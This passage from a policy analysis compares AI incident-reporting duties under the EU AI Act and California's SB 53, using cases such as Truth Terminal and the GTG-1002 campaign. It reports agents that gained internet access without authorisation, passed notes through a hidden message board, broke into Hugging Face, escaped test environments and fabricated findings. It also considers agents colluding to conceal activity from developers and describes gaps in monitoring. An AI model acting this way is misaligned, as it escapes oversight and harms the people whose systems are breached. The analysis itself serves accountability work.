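Article 3(49) refers to incidents of an AI *system*, but Article 55 applies to providers of *models*. An agent is a system because it is more than the model alone. Suppose the booking agent in Lyon tells a patient with a spreading infection to wait three weeks, and she ends up in hospital. The French software firm provides the system but has no duty under Article 73 if the system is not high-risk. The American company has a duty under Article 55, but it could argue that the incident happened in a system it did not build.

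The Commission acknowledges in the draft that the definition covers only systems. Its July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models apply the definition to models as well. The Commission defines a serious incident under Article 55 as any incident or malfunction of a general-purpose model that directly or indirectly leads to one of the same four harms. The American company would therefore have to ask whether its model gave the bad advice or the French firm's software garbled a correct answer.

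The Act's preamble supports the Commission's reading. ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 115 Mandatory reporting of risk events* describes the duty as arising when "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". A recital helps to interpret a law but does not create duties. The mention of development matters because some multi-agent episodes have happened inside the developer's own company. How far the duty extends to tests before a model's market release is disputed, and the answer affects the Hugging Face case.

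### Cybersecurity breaches

In the Commission's guidelines, the AI Office considers that providers must also report "serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure", which Article 3(49) does not list as a harm. These include cyberattacks and the exfiltration of a model's parameters, whether by an intruder or by the model itself.

It is unclear whether this covers agents that break into someone else's computers. On a narrow reading, "related to the model" means the breach affects the provider's own model or the machines that run it. Article 55(1)(d), one of the two provisions the Commission cites in support, fits this reading because it requires providers to protect the model and its infrastructure. On a broad reading, an attack by the model is also related to it. The other provision, Article 55(1)(b), requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks,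 and the Code of Practice lists large-scale cyberattacks among those risks.

The Code's reporting rules favour the broad reading. They apply when the "involvement" of the provider's model led to a serious cybersecurity breach, and they do not specify whose computers must be affected.

A provider could also challenge the extension. The Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority over any competing interpretation, and Article 3(49) does not mention breaches. The provider could therefore argue that a break-in that caused none of the four harms is not a serious incident, and that the Code only sets a shorter deadline for break-ins that did cause one. This argument has some force, since Commission guidelines cannot amend the Act. But a provider that relied on it would risk enforcement by the Commission, which has already published the opposite view.

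### How providers find incidents

Independent experts drafted the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published on 10 July 2025. Commitment 9 of its Safety and Security chapter, which is for providers of models with systemic risk, covers serious incidents. Signing is voluntary, but providers that do not sign still have the duty under Article 55 and must show the AI Office how they comply, for instance by comparing their own measures with the Code's. According to the Commission's guidelines, they may also receive more requests for information.

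Signatories agree to look for incidents beyond their own records by reviewing police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. They also consider monitoring methods such as user feedback, privacy-preserving logs of the model's inputs and outputs, and searches of software repositories and known malware for signs of how people use the model. A signatory that runs its own product on its own model has to monitor the model there too.

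These methods are weaker when agents from several companies interact. A newspaper may report that hundreds of agents manipulated a market but not name the models behind them. Each provider could search for its own agents, but the Code does not require providers to combine their logs, and a single company may be unable to reconstruct the whole event.

### What a report contains

Commitment 9 requires signatories to record and report nine things, to the best of their knowledge:

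1. when the incident started and ended;
2. the harm, and who suffered it;
3. the chain of events that led to it;
4. the model involved;
5. what material exists on the model's involvement;
6. what the provider has done or intends to do;
7. what it recommends that the authorities do;
8. a root cause analysis, covering the model's outputs, the inputs behind them and any failure of safeguards;
9. connected patterns from monitoring, such as data on near misses.

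The first seven items belong in the initial report, and the other two can follow later. No item requires signatories to state how many agents took part or whether other companies' models were involved. An honest account of a multi-agent episode would still have to mention both, because messages from other agents are part of the chain of events and the inputs. This makes the European report much more informative than the short statement that SB 53 requires. Signatories must keep the documentation for at least five years.

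Near misses alone do not trigger a report under Commitment 9. The AI Office can still learn of them through the Model Report, in which a signatory explains before release why it considers a model's systemic risks acceptable. If a near miss seriously undermines that explanation, the signatory must update the report and give the AI Office the new version within five business days of confirming the update. The near miss can involve "a similar model", which may belong to a competitor, so a multi-agent near miss at one company could lead several others to update their reports.

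### The deadlines

The Act says only "without undue delay", and the Code turns this into a fixed number of days for each kind of harm.

| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report due within | Listed in Article 3(49)? |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Yes |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | No |
| Death | 10 days | Yes |
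| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days | Yes |

The period starts when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. Suppose a company discovers a break-in on 1 September, and on 10 September a provider finds instances of its model in the attackers' traffic. If the provider reasonably suspects that those instances contributed to the break-in, its initial report is due by 15 September, even if the investigation continues into October. The Code allows a delay only "in exceptional circumstances".

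The signatory files an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. The final report is due within 60 days of resolution. An incident counts as resolved once the signatory has repaired the harm where possible and taken measures to assess and reduce the related systemic risk. The signatory may include other similar incidents that occur within the reporting period in its reports on the first one.

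That last rule could suit a string of break-ins by agents on one model. Under the Code, unlike under SB 53, it does not matter whether five break-ins count as one incident or five, as long as each is serious enough by itself. But the Code does not allow adding up harms that are each too small to report, so grouping does not make diffused harm reportable.

The five-day limit for breaches is also the largest practical difference between the two laws. If agents break into a company and copy its files without injuring anyone or deceiving their developer, SB 53 may require no report, but a European signatory that accepts the Commission's broad reading would have to report within five days.

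### The Commission's template

On 4 November 2025 the Commission published a form for these reports. The form's fields follow the information required by Commitment 9, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). Providers submit reports through EU SEND, a platform for confidential documents, according to the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

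act legal remarks in its note on the template that one would expect a field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, which implies that the template has none. The draft form for high-risk systems, the European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), has one. It also has fields for the date the company detected the incident and the date it realised that it had to report it. SB 53 does not specify which of these dates starts its 15-day period. Recording both would at least show an authority how long a company took to decide that it had to report.

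The Commission expects providers to track information before anything goes wrong. As act legal explains, the warning signs are often scattered and short-lived, and they may be gone by the time the provider learns of the harm. This is especially true of agents, because an instance may run for a few minutes and leave only its logs. If the operator deletes those, investigators may never learn what the instance told other agents.

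### What the Code says about interacting models

The Code mentions interaction between models several times, mostly in an appendix on the sources of systemic risk. The appendix lists a tendency to "collude" with other AI models or systems, and a tendency towards "mis-coordination or conflict" with them. It separately lists interactions with other models and systems, and the ability to run many copies in parallel, as sources of risk. Elsewhere, the Code suggests safety measures for groups of agents, such as ways to identify which model an agent runs on, special communication protocols and tools for monitoring incidents.

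Signatories therefore have to consider collusion when they assess a model's risks, but they have to report it only if it leads to one of the harms in the table above. If agents on two companies' models agreed to conceal their activity from both companies, and a technician stopped them before anyone was hurt, the event would be a near miss at most. In California it might qualify as deception of the developer if it demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. This is one of the few kinds of event for which SB 53 is broader than the European rules.

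The Code also defines loss of control as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and treats it as a systemic risk to assess and reduce. Loss of control does not trigger Commitment 9 unless there is also a breach or a listed harm.

### Article 73 and its postponement

The provider of a high-risk system has 15 days to report most serious incidents, 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The two-day limit also applies to a "widespread infringement", a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests across several member states. The draft guidance gives public health and the functioning of democratic institutions as examples of these interests.

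The concept of a widespread infringement is the closest the reporting rules come to recognising diffused harm. One version of the definition requires the same operator to commit the infringement in at least three member states, which fits a collective of agents from a single developer. The other version does not mention a common operator. However, the Commission, in its draft, interprets Article 73 as covering a widespread infringement only if it is also a serious incident. On that reading, the concept shortens the deadline for some reports but does not require any new ones.

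Providers must investigate the incident without delay. Before informing the authority, they may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The draft lists changes to log files and decision-making algorithms among the alterations to consider. A company would therefore have to notify the authority before retraining its misbehaving agents.

Other EU laws cover part of the reporting duty in some sectors. For energy, water and other infrastructure, the draft requires Article 73 reports only for breaches of fundamental rights, because operators already report other incidents under the NIS2 Directive, an EU cybersecurity law. NIS2 requires an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. It also covers events that are merely capable of causing severe disruption. If agents attacked a power company, a national authority might hear of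 it from the victim even if no AI provider had a duty to report. But the victim may not know that the attackers were AI agents, or whose models they used.

The draft guidance's interpretations are best treated as provisional because it is unclear whether the Commission has issued a final version. The Commission released the draft for consultation on 26 September 2025 (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025), and the consultation closed on 7 November (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission closes consultation on draft guidance on Article 73*, 2025). The law firm Latham & Watkins (2025) expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026.

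Most rules on high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 or 2 August 2027, as the European Commission noted. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, postponed them by 16 and 12 months respectively, to the dates in the first table above. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

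artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives the original start date of 2 August 2026 for the article. Article 73 is not in the same chapter as the main rules on high-risk systems, so someone might argue that the Omnibus did not postpone it. Little would follow from this in practice. The duty covers only high-risk systems, and it has little to apply to until the rules that classify them take effect. None of the episodes from 2024 to 2026 would therefore have required a report under Article 73, and only Article 55 remains to test them against.

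### Deployers, downstream firms and the public

A deployer that identifies a serious incident in a high-risk system must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. In its draft, the European Commission interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer within another 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's duties, including reporting the incident. For example, a hospital whose supplier has gone bankrupt would have to report the incident itself.

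Users of general-purpose models have no such duty. The Code asks signatories to tell downstream firms, users and others about any direct channels for reporting incidents to the signatory or the authorities. The dental practice in Lyon could use such a channel to report what its booking agent did, but it doesn't have to. This leaves a reporting gap for cross-deployer collectives, because the deployers see the harm first but only the model providers have to report it.

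Companies that build products on someone else's model can complain to the AI Office under Article 89(2) if they believe the model's provider has broken the Act, but they must give reasons. The French software firm could complain that the American company failed to report an incident, but it would first have to find out that no report exists, and the AI Office keeps what it receives confidential.

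Under Article 85 of the Act, anyone who suspects a breach can complain to a national market surveillance authority. But that authority cannot punish a failure to report under Article 55, because only the Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose models. California's system is simpler because the public can report directly to Cal OES.

The AI Office can ask a provider for information, evaluate its model and request that it withdraw the model from the market. The Commission can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It may reduce a fine for a provider that has followed the Code. For a provider with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum is €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

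## The incident criteria developers set for themselves

SB 53 requires each large frontier developer to publish a "frontier AI framework", a document describing how the company manages catastrophic risks. In AGORA's copy of the law, the framework must address ten topics, including "identifying and responding to critical safety incidents" and the risk from the company's internal use of its own models. The law gives no further instructions on how the framework should cover incidents, so a company may describe its procedures in a page and doesn't have to explain how it would classify a near miss or an event involving many agents.

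Once a developer publishes its framework, it must comply with it, may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, and has 30 days to publish any material change with a justification. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it noted that companies would face "monetary penalties" for breaking these commitments. Developers therefore have a reason to promise little. A company that promised in its framework to report every near miss to Cal OES would probably violate SB 53 if it skipped one, even though the statute itself requires no such report.

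OpenAI and Anthropic each have one document to comply with the law and one voluntary document. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as its California framework and as the public summary of its European one. OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework describes its own approach and may define catastrophic risk differently. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework for the law and a voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Voluntary documents are easier to change, and the changelog of that policy lists five versions between February and July 2026. SB 53 still applies to voluntary documents in one respect, because it forbids misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, wherever they appear.

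The publication duty also covers Google, Meta and xAI if they pass the law's thresholds. OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules are the most relevant to multi-agent episodes because the best-documented break-ins by test agents in 2026 involved their models.

### How OpenAI sorts incidents

OpenAI handles incidents under an internal AI Safety Incident Response Plan. In its framework, the company says that the plan's definitions are "optimized for operational decision-making" and that the plan covers more than the events the law makes reportable.

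Suppose a monitor flags two agents passing notes through a folder they were not supposed to use. OpenAI staff first decide whether this is a safety incident and how severe it is. A response team then contains it and investigates its root cause, scope and impact. Finally, OpenAI analyses whether the event meets "the criteria for external reporting under applicable laws and regulations", or whether it should tell anyone else.

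OpenAI thus has its own criteria for which incidents its staff must handle, but relies on the law's criteria to decide which ones to report to the authorities. When it makes that decision, OpenAI itself answers the questions SB 53 leaves unsettled, such as when a catastrophic risk has materialised. The framework makes one OpenAI company responsible for compliance in California and another for compliance in the EU, but it does not name the official who decides whether to report. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI promised to take its completed review to its Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee.

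The framework does not reproduce the plan's definitions, so an outsider cannot tell whether the company counts a near miss as an incident. It never mentions near misses or interaction between agents, and each of its risk tiers describes what a single model can do. It does list "on- or off-platform activity" among the things staff review to detect incidents, and that phrase could cover a model's conduct on a customer's computers.

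The criteria are less clear about internal testing. OpenAI applies its risk assessment to models it has deployed externally and "in some cases internally", where the risk comes from a model circumventing oversight. A research model in a test may not count as deployed, but SB 53's reporting duty is not limited to deployed models.

OpenAI also paraphrases the statute loosely in places. Its loss-of-control category lists the four crimes from SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk but omits unsupervised cyberattacks. Cyberattacks appear in a separate category, which is mostly about helping human attackers. An employee using the framework as a checklist might be unsure where to put an attack that no human ordered, though the omission does not reduce the company's legal duty.

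### What Anthropic has made public

Anthropic announced its compliance framework shortly before SB 53 took effect. In that announcement and in its Transparency Hub, last updated in July 2026, Anthropic says the framework covers how the company protects model weights and responds to "safety incidents". Neither summary defines a safety incident or explains who decides whether to report one.

Anthropic's Transparency Hub describes how concerns reach the company. Employees have an emergency alert system for harmful uses of Anthropic's services, a forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an anonymous channel for reporting violations of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Users can report safety problems by email. These channels help Anthropic learn of an incident, but they do not determine when it reports one to an authority.

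Anthropic's legislative proposals show more clearly which criteria it prefers. In a framework for federal law, Anthropic (2026) recommended a definition of catastrophic risk in line with SB 53's. According to gentic.news, Anthropic also proposed a 15-day reporting period and counted a model's deception of its developer as a critical safety incident. The proposed computing threshold, 10^25 operations, is a tenth of California's. Anthropic would therefore consider extending the reporting duty to smaller models, but only at companies with large AI revenues or research budgets.

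Anthropic publishes some failures that SB 53 would probably not cover. In its August 2026 Risk Report, it disclosed that contractors had chatted with its models while filters against bioweapons were off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic thought this very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, but it changed its assessment of the risk in February from "very low" to "low". Such reports appear every three to six months, which is too infrequent for early warning.

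### What changed after July 2026

OpenAI's main problem in July was internal escalation. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company acknowledges that in late May an internal team had seen agents using an improvised message board and gaining internet access they should not have had. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand its significance.

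OpenAI is strengthening its response plan with clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. Automated alerts page researchers and security engineers when a model's actions look misaligned or dangerous. If responders can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This resembles a near-miss rule because responders must act even if nobody has been hurt, but it covers only what happens inside OpenAI.

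The company also began rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The only change to the web page of its legal framework was a new link to the article on the break-in in late August, according to *Change record* (2026) by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms.

On 16 September OpenAI introduced a separate framework for telling the public about misalignment. It defines misalignment as behaviour inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Any employee may flag a case. Investigators establish what happened and whether it affected anyone outside the company, then assign it to one of three tracks:

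- cases ready for disclosure, which OpenAI aims to publish within six business days;
- cases that need a minor investigation, within 12 business days;
- complex cases, which have no fixed deadline and may involve notifying third parties.

The most serious multi-agent episodes will probably be complex, so the public may wait longest to learn about them. SB 53's 15-day reporting deadline still applies to any that qualify as critical safety incidents.

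One of the first six reports concerns a small multi-agent episode. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that in April 2026, several agents completing a workbook together struggled to share files. One of them uploaded the files to the public internet and sent the others a link. SB 53 would almost certainly not require a report of this because nobody was hurt and the upload does little to show an increased risk of catastrophe. The AZB's *OpenAI to Regularly Report AI Misbehavior in New Transparency Push* says that future reports will address coordination between models.

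Anthropic's changes mostly concern containment. After its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests, the company built a classifier (an automated filter) that detects attempts to escape a test environment. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. Anthropic also asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to monitor each run and end any that leaves its permitted scope. These practices set no deadline for telling Anthropic about an incident, and the company announced no new rule on when it will tell an authority.

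US Representative Greg Casar complained in a letter of 2 September that Anthropic had not fully answered his question about its protocols for escalating incidents to leadership and reporting them to the government and affected parties (Casar, 2026).

The table compares the three sets of rules whose criteria are public. It omits Anthropic's compliance framework because the company's summaries do not define an incident.

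| | OpenAI's legal framework | OpenAI's disclosure framework, September 2026 | Anthropic's practices for testers, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts? | "AI safety incidents" under an internal plan; for outside reports, what the law requires | Behaviour against a model's goals, instructions or safety constraints | A run that leaves its permitted scope |
| Near misses? | Not mentioned | Yes, since no harm is necessary | Yes, since no harm is necessary |
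| Who decides? | Unnamed staff, under the internal plan | Senior safety and alignment leaders | A monitor flags the run to a human |
| Who hears of it? | Authorities if the law requires it; others if OpenAI thinks it advisable | The public, and possibly affected third parties | A human overseeing the test |
| Internal testing? | "In some cases", for risk assessment | Yes | Yes, Anthropic follows the same practices |
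| Several agents? | Not mentioned | Yes, in one of the first reports | Not mentioned |
| Customers' systems? | Possibly, through review of "off-platform activity" | Yes, according to The AZB | Only outside testers' systems |
| Compared with SB 53 | Broader inside the company, the same for outside reports | Broader, but voluntary | Broader, but with no report to an authority |

### What a developer can see

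A developer can apply these criteria only to events it knows about. Suppose the booking agent in Lyon cancels a patient's appointment. The French firm's software sends the conversation to the American company's model through an API. The model returns a request to cancel the appointment. The software carries out the request and may confirm the cancellation to the model.

The American company can log the text that passes in each direction, but it cannot check the dental practice's calendar or follow up on what happened to the patient. If the software firm's code cancels the wrong appointment and reports success, the log will look normal.

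A second agent makes the record harder to interpret. Suppose the patient's assistant, which runs on another company's model, asked for the cancellation. The American company receives the request as ordinary text, which may not show that an AI wrote it or which model it used. The other developer holds the rest of the exchange in its own logs. If the assistant runs on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, the model's developer may have no logs.

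Privacy commitments limit the record further. Anthropic treats customers' content as confidential, and outside evaluators use its models with "zero data retention" when eligible, which means Anthropic does not store the content. This protects customers and keeps test questions secret, but where the setting applies, Anthropic cannot later use its own logs to reconstruct what an agent did.

Developers could piece together an episode involving their agents by comparing records. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, have agreed to exchange some safety information. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), the agreement covers exploitable flaws, threats involving unauthorised access to or manipulation of frontier models, and capabilities that could do large-scale harm, but the details of its use are unclear. Two companies' booking agents that keep cancelling each other's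 appointments would not obviously fit any of these categories.

A developer can see much more of what agents do when it runs them itself, but it still has to monitor them. OpenAI's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, were not running on the tests that led to the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI later estimated that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems.

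Anthropic also admitted that, while it was monitoring its internal coding agents, it generally ran automated reviews of evaluations only afterwards and on a sample of transcripts. The earliest of its three disclosed incidents happened in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months, according to Casar's summary of the company's answers. Anthropic started reviewing its transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed its own case. A developer that does not monitor its tests may never discover what happens in them, and so may never have to report it under SB 53.

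### Arguments over narrow criteria

Developers argue for light, adaptable reporting rules. Anthropic favours "flexible, lightweight requirements" and warns against locking in technical approaches that may later stop making sense. It supported SB 53 partly because the law would formalise what many developers already did.

OpenAI emphasises uniform rules. Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, welcomes the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois as steps toward a common national baseline. An authority would find it hard to compare reports if each developer used its own broader definition. A narrow definition for outside reports may also make employees more candid, since they can flag a minor problem internally without starting a legal process. OpenAI's two-layer system allows for this, although the company does not give candour as a reason for the system.

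Congress left the definition of a reportable incident open when it passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in critical infrastructure, and four years later the definition was still not settled, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. This is a good argument for precise criteria, but they can also be broad. A criterion such as "an agent gained internet access that its developer had not authorised" is fairly precise, and it would cover many near misses.

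Critics object that developers judge themselves. In February 2026, safety experts claimed that OpenAI had failed to apply safeguards its Preparedness Framework required for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which it said the model had not shown. Fortune (2026) noted that the agents in the Hugging Face case reportedly operated on their own for days, which would seem to meet that condition. The dispute was about safeguards, but companies also interpret their own incident criteria, and outsiders usually don't see the result.

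Voluntary disclosure can also come late. OpenAI published the April file-sharing episode in September, and The Indian Express reports that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI also disclosed misalignment incidents months after they happened. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face case shows the need for better information-sharing requirements.

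The late-May warning at OpenAI is the best evidence for including near misses. OpenAI concedes that it should have responded sooner to some early signals. A duty to report unauthorised internet access would have given the team that saw the warning a reason to write it up and pass it on. The duty might still have failed, because someone would have had to recognise that the event qualified.

The burden of broader criteria depends heavily on where the agents run. In in-house tests, the developer can record everything and has no customer's privacy to protect, so reporting near misses would mostly take staff time. When agents run on customers' systems, the developer would have to monitor its customers much more closely, and it would still see only its own model's part of the event. Developers therefore have a much weaker case for narrow criteria for single-developer collectives than for cross-deployer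 ones.

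## Truth Terminal in 2024 and the GTG-1002 espionage campaign in 2025

Truth Terminal is a chatbot whose posts on X helped make a joke cryptocurrency worth more than $1 billion on paper in late 2024. GTG-1002 is Anthropic's name for a group of human attackers who used many instances of its model Claude to break into companies and government agencies in 2025. Nobody clearly controlled how the Truth Terminal episode turned out, whereas the attackers directed the GTG-1002 campaign from start to finish.

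### From a conversation to a cryptocurrency

On 19 March 2024 Andy Ayrey, who runs a small digital consultancy in New Zealand, launched a website called Infinite Backrooms. It showed two instances of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus talking to each other about the nature of existence, according to Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel*. Ayrey's script told the instances to let their imagination run free and promised that he would intervene if things became dangerous, but he never did, according to *Truth Terminal*, a reconstruction of events on the LessWrong forum. Some of the conversations produced a mock religion based on an obscene internet image.

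Ayrey picked out the conversations he liked and had another instance of Claude help him write a paper about the religion. He then created Truth Terminal by fine-tuning (further training) one of Meta's open-weight Llama models on the paper and about 500 of the strangest conversations. According to Pirate Wires, he had wanted an AI copy of himself that would talk to Claude forever, but an error in his code gave too much weight to moments when something he said made Claude refuse.

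The bot began posting on X on 17 June 2024. In July the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in bitcoin after it listed launching a cryptocurrency among its plans, but someone else launched one first. On the evening of 10 October the bot posted about an invented species, "Goatseus Maximus", and about an hour later a user sent it a link to a new token of that name, GOAT. Ayrey asked the bot whether it endorsed the token. Twelve minutes later the bot said it did, and people rushed to buy it.

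The Truth Terminal case was a multi-agent episode because the religion, and therefore the joke behind the token, came from instances of Claude influencing one another. But by the time money was involved, there was only one bot, and the traders were mostly or entirely human.

### How much Ayrey controlled

Sources disagree about how independently the bot posted. The LessWrong account describes it as posting autonomously. International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding* reports Ayrey saying that the bot's posts were "its own" but that he filtered them before they went out. In Agnew's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, an interview for the Collective Intelligence Project, Ayrey says he chose among continuations of the bot's text and steered it toward the novel ones. Ayrey's descriptions are the better evidence because he operated the bot.

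Ayrey therefore had considerable control over what the bot posted, and he asked the question that led to the endorsement. He did not control the token, which CoinGecko's *Goatseus Maximus* attributes to an anonymous user of Pump.fun, a website where anyone can create tokens. Ayrey told Agnew he was unsure whether the "agent" in the story was the model, the bot with him selecting its output, or the ideas that persuaded people to create tokens.

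### What buyers lost

GOAT reached a market value of $722 million within two weeks, according to Fortune's *Solana soars 19% thanks to an AI memecoin frenzy* (2024). Its price peaked at $1.36 on 17 November, according to CoinMarketCap's *Goatseus Maximus*. McGrath (2024) reported in *Ew* that its market value peaked at $1.3 billion that month and had dropped to $510 million by 19 December. By October 2026 it was about $14 million, 99% below the peak.

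These figures do not show how much buyers lost, and none of these sources gives a total. Market value is the latest price multiplied by the number of tokens, here about a billion, and most holders never paid the peak price. Someone who bought 1,000 tokens at the peak spent about $1,350 and would now hold tokens worth $14, while someone who bought on the first day at a fraction of a cent per token could still be ahead. Much of what late buyers lost went to the people who sold to them.

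Even if the losses were known, they probably would not count under SB 53, which refers to "damage to, or loss of, property". When a token's price falls, someone who bought 1,000 tokens still has all 1,000, and they work as they did before.

A lawyer for the buyers could still argue that a fall in the price of a token like GOAT counts as damage to property under SB 53. The law expressly excludes lost share value, an exclusion the legislature would not have needed if a drop in price could never be damage to property. GOAT falls outside that exclusion because it gives its holder no part of any company, so it is not a share. But legislatures often add exclusions just to remove doubt, and this one more likely shows that lawmakers did not want to count market losses at all. No authority beyond the text supports either reading.

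If price drops counted, whether an incident met the $1 billion threshold would also depend on when someone measured the loss. GOAT had lost about $790 million of its value by 19 December 2024. The loss passed $1 billion only later, as interest in the token faded further, without any new act by the bot.

The EU's property test gives a similar result. A 99% fall in value is far above the 5% guideline in the Commission's draft guidance, but owners can still use the tokens for their intended purpose, which is trading. GOAT still had over $1 million in daily trading in October 2026.

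### No listed conduct, and a model that was too small

SB 53 would not cover Truth Terminal even if the losses counted. The bot did not attack a computer, help make a weapon or evade its user's control. The closest item on SB 53's list is theft, which can include obtaining money through lies. But buyers received the GOAT they paid for, and no source shows that the bot knowingly misled them about it. The LessWrong account calls the episode market manipulation, which is not on the list. Ayrey's filtering would also weigh against coverage, because theft counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight.

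The model's training computation was also below both laws' thresholds. Engineers estimate this computation by multiplying a model's parameter count by the number of tokens (pieces of words) in its training data, then by six. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on roughly 15 trillion tokens, so a 70-billion-parameter model would have taken about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, around a sixteenth of California's threshold. Ayrey's fine-tuning added almost nothing.

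The Llama version is uncertain. The LessWrong account identifies it as Llama 3.1-70b, but Meta released that model in late July 2024, weeks after the bot started posting. Agnew mentions just "Llama 70b". The uncertainty does not affect the result, because the earlier Llama models of that size took no more computation to train.

Claude 3 Opus might have met the EU's compute threshold, but Anthropic has not published its training compute. The model's role was also remote, although one could argue under the EU's causation test that neither the bot nor the boom would have happened without the conversations. However, the two instances did what Ayrey had asked, so it is hard to identify an incident or malfunction, and there is still no listed harm.

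Truth Terminal is therefore not reportable under either law, even assuming that both had been in force in 2024.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

Anthropic detected the GTG-1002 campaign in mid-September 2025 and disclosed it on 13 November. Almost everything known about it comes from Anthropic, mainly from its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic concluded with high confidence that the attackers worked for the Chinese state. China's Foreign Ministry responded that China does not support hacking.

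The attackers targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in what Anthropic calls a "handful" of cases. They ran groups of instances of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. One part of the system divided each attack into small tasks and passed them to other instances without revealing the attack's overall purpose. The attackers also posed as employees of a cybersecurity firm carrying out defensive tests. The instances formed a collective controlled by one operator and running on one developer's model.

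Anthropic estimates that the agents did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The table shows how Anthropic's report divides the work in each campaign. The times come from two examples in the report.

| Stage | Agents | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Minimal involvement | Picked the organisations |
| Finding weaknesses and breaking in | One to four hours of work | Two to ten minutes, to review the findings and approve the break-in |
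| Moving through the network | Collected logins and tested where they worked | Reviewed the logins and authorised access to especially sensitive systems |
| Taking data | Two to six hours of work | Five to twenty minutes, to review the results and approve what to take |
| Keeping records | Wrote them automatically | No role described |

In a shorter announcement, Anthropic puts the number of critical human decisions at "perhaps 4-6" per campaign.

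### Doubts about the agents' share

Several security researchers thought Anthropic had exaggerated the agents' independence. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reports the view that the company had played down the human role. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*, a news summary from DeepLearning.AI, reports that independent researchers had found that agents could not yet carry out tasks with many steps without human input. They also saw little advantage over hacking tools that have existed for decades, and one of them, Kevin Beaumont, wrote that the attackers "aren't inventing something new here".

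General doubt about what agents can do is less plausible now that OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face, in July 2026, without anyone ordering them to, but that does not establish what happened in September 2025. Anthropic inferred the agents' share of the work from the speed, number and pattern of requests, and its report contains no logs that an outsider could check. A day after the announcement, Anthropic also corrected its claim of thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests in total, "often multiple per second".

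Anthropic's report partly supports the sceptics. Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made up data, such as logins that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results carefully. That checking takes human work, which Anthropic may not have been able to see because the company observes only what passes through Claude.

SB 53 has no test based on the share of work, so the exact percentage matters less than it might seem. A person may supervise a long operation while making only a few decisions, and typing half the commands may not amount to supervision if the person doesn't understand them.

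### Was there "no meaningful human oversight"?

The full phrase in AGORA's copy of SB 53 is "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* and Goodwin both read this condition as applying to cyberattacks as well as to the listed crimes. All three must be absent, so meaningful supervision alone would take an attack outside the definition, even if nobody intervened.

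The attackers seem to have provided human oversight. They chose the victims, approved each move from surveying a target to breaking in, and decided what to take. By refusing at any of these points, they could have stopped that part of the attack. One heading in Anthropic's report describes "autonomous operations with human supervision", and "supervision" is one of the words the statute uses. Elsewhere the company refers to "minimal human oversight" and a lack of "substantial human intervention", but the first phrase still implies some oversight.

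The best argument against this conclusion is that the supervision was not *meaningful*. Ten minutes is a short time to review up to four hours of technical work, especially when some of the findings are false. In Anthropic's example of data extraction, the human approved what to take only after the agents had downloaded the results. If the attackers approved whatever the agents proposed, their approval was a formality. But Anthropic does not report how often the attackers refused or changed a plan, and the need to validate Claude's results suggests they read those results with some care.

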